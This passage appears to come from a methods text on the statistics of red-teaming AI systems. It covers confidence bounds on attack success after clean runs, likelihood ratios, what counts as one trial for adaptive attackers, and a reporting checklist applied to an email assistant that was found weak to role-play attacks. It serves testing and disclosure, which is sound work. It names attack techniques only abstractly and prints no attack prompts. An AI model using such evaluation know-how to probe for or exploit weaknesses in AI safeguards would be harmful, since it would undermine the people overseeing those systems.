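If no attack succeeds, no failure type has occurred once, so the Good-Turing estimate based on failure types is zero after five attempts and after five hundred. The testers then need to know what failure rates the clean result rules out. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would leave $n$ independent attempts without a success 5% of the time:

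$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For a technique with no successes in 30 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%. For one cell with no successes in five attempts, it is 45%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. The 30 attempts come from six cells of five, and a correlation of 0.1 within cells would raise the 9.5% bound to about 11% under the kind of model that Kaur recommends for clustered results.

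Excluding a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 clean attempts, and excluding 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares the probability of the result under two hypotheses. If $p_u$ is a worryingly high failure rate and $p_s$ an acceptable one, then for a clean result

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

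Multiplying the prior odds that the system has the higher rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 240 clean attempts give a ratio of 0.30, so the odds of the higher rate fall to less than a third of their prior value. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.89, so the same result barely changes the odds.

The table shows how many clean attempts Kaur's analysis requires when the acceptable rate is half the high one.

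| What the clean result should do | High rate 1% | High rate 0.1% | High rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the high rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur derives the required change in the odds from how bad each wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds that the system is unsafe must fall to 1 to 100 before release makes sense. This stopping rule is useful because the developer has to state how bad each error would be. The number of attempts needed depends heavily on which two rates the developer compares. With a high rate of 1%, 915 clean attempts are enough if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, and 509 are enough if it is 0.1%.

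A single failure can be evidence for the lower of two failure rates. In 520 attempts, a rate of 1% would produce about five failures, so one failure is evidence for 0.5% over 1%. It also proves that the system can fail, and no number of clean attempts can disprove that. A team looking for any failure should therefore interpret the result differently from a team estimating a rate.

### What counts as one trial

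These calculations count independent trials, but an adaptive attacker's attempts depend on earlier ones. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires another run from the start, with a different attacker or random seed and no information from the first.

A single campaign that finds no failures can be strong evidence that a system is acceptable. Suppose the campaign would find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth. If the campaign would instead find a failure in 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and the odds fall only to two-thirds. An attacker that succeeds against nearly every system therefore provides little evidence about whether a particular system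 is unsafe.

To estimate these percentages, testers need to run the attacker on systems whose weaknesses they know. The email assistant's testers could check how often a fresh attacker finds the role-play weakness in the version from before the repair. They would also need an assistant they consider acceptable, which is harder to obtain. Kaur notes that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against these models.

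What counts as one trial differs between parts of the email assistant campaign. The testers fixed each batch before running it, so its planned attempts can count separately, with an allowance for correlation within cells. If they use 80 attempts in the second batch for adaptive attacks, with ten in each of eight scenarios, those attempts count as at most eight trials. Each trial tests a different technique, so they provide little evidence about any one technique.

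### A checklist for the report

Published results often omit the numbers that readers need for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the results were correlated.

The checklist below uses the email assistant's campaign, with a reserve of 96 and two targeted attempts in each of the 72 role-play cells. It assumes that the first batch's three successes outside role-play came from three different techniques, and that no further technique worked in the second batch.

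| Item | What to report | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Target | version, settings and any changes between batches | one version throughout |
| Taxonomy | version, factors and levels, rule for failure types, date of every change | version 1, with 576 cells and no changes |
| Budget and stopping rule | planned and actual attempts per stage, and when the testers chose the rule | 240 + 240, fixed before the first batch |
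| Selection rule | how the testers chose each batch | covering array, then role-play because it worked in 9 of 30 attempts |
| Coverage reserve | size and how the testers chose its cells | 96 attempts, one in each of 96 new cells |
| Tried coverage by stage | share of pairs, triples and cells | pairs 100%, then 100%; triples 38%, then 86%; cells 8%, then 34% |
| Success coverage by stage | techniques and cells with at least one success | 4 of 8 techniques after each stage; cells listed separately |
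| Judge | definition of success, error rates, number of verdicts that a person checked | a person read all successes and a sample of failures |
| Results | successes and trials for each technique, with targeted and reserve attempts separate | four techniques with no success in 42 attempts each, so rates up to 6.9% remain possible |
| Dependence | trial unit, attempts per cell, correlation, what adaptive attackers could see | single attempts, five per cell in the first batch; no adaptive attackers |
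| Untested cells | a list, with the reason for any deliberate omission | 378 cells and 70 triples, none involving role-play |
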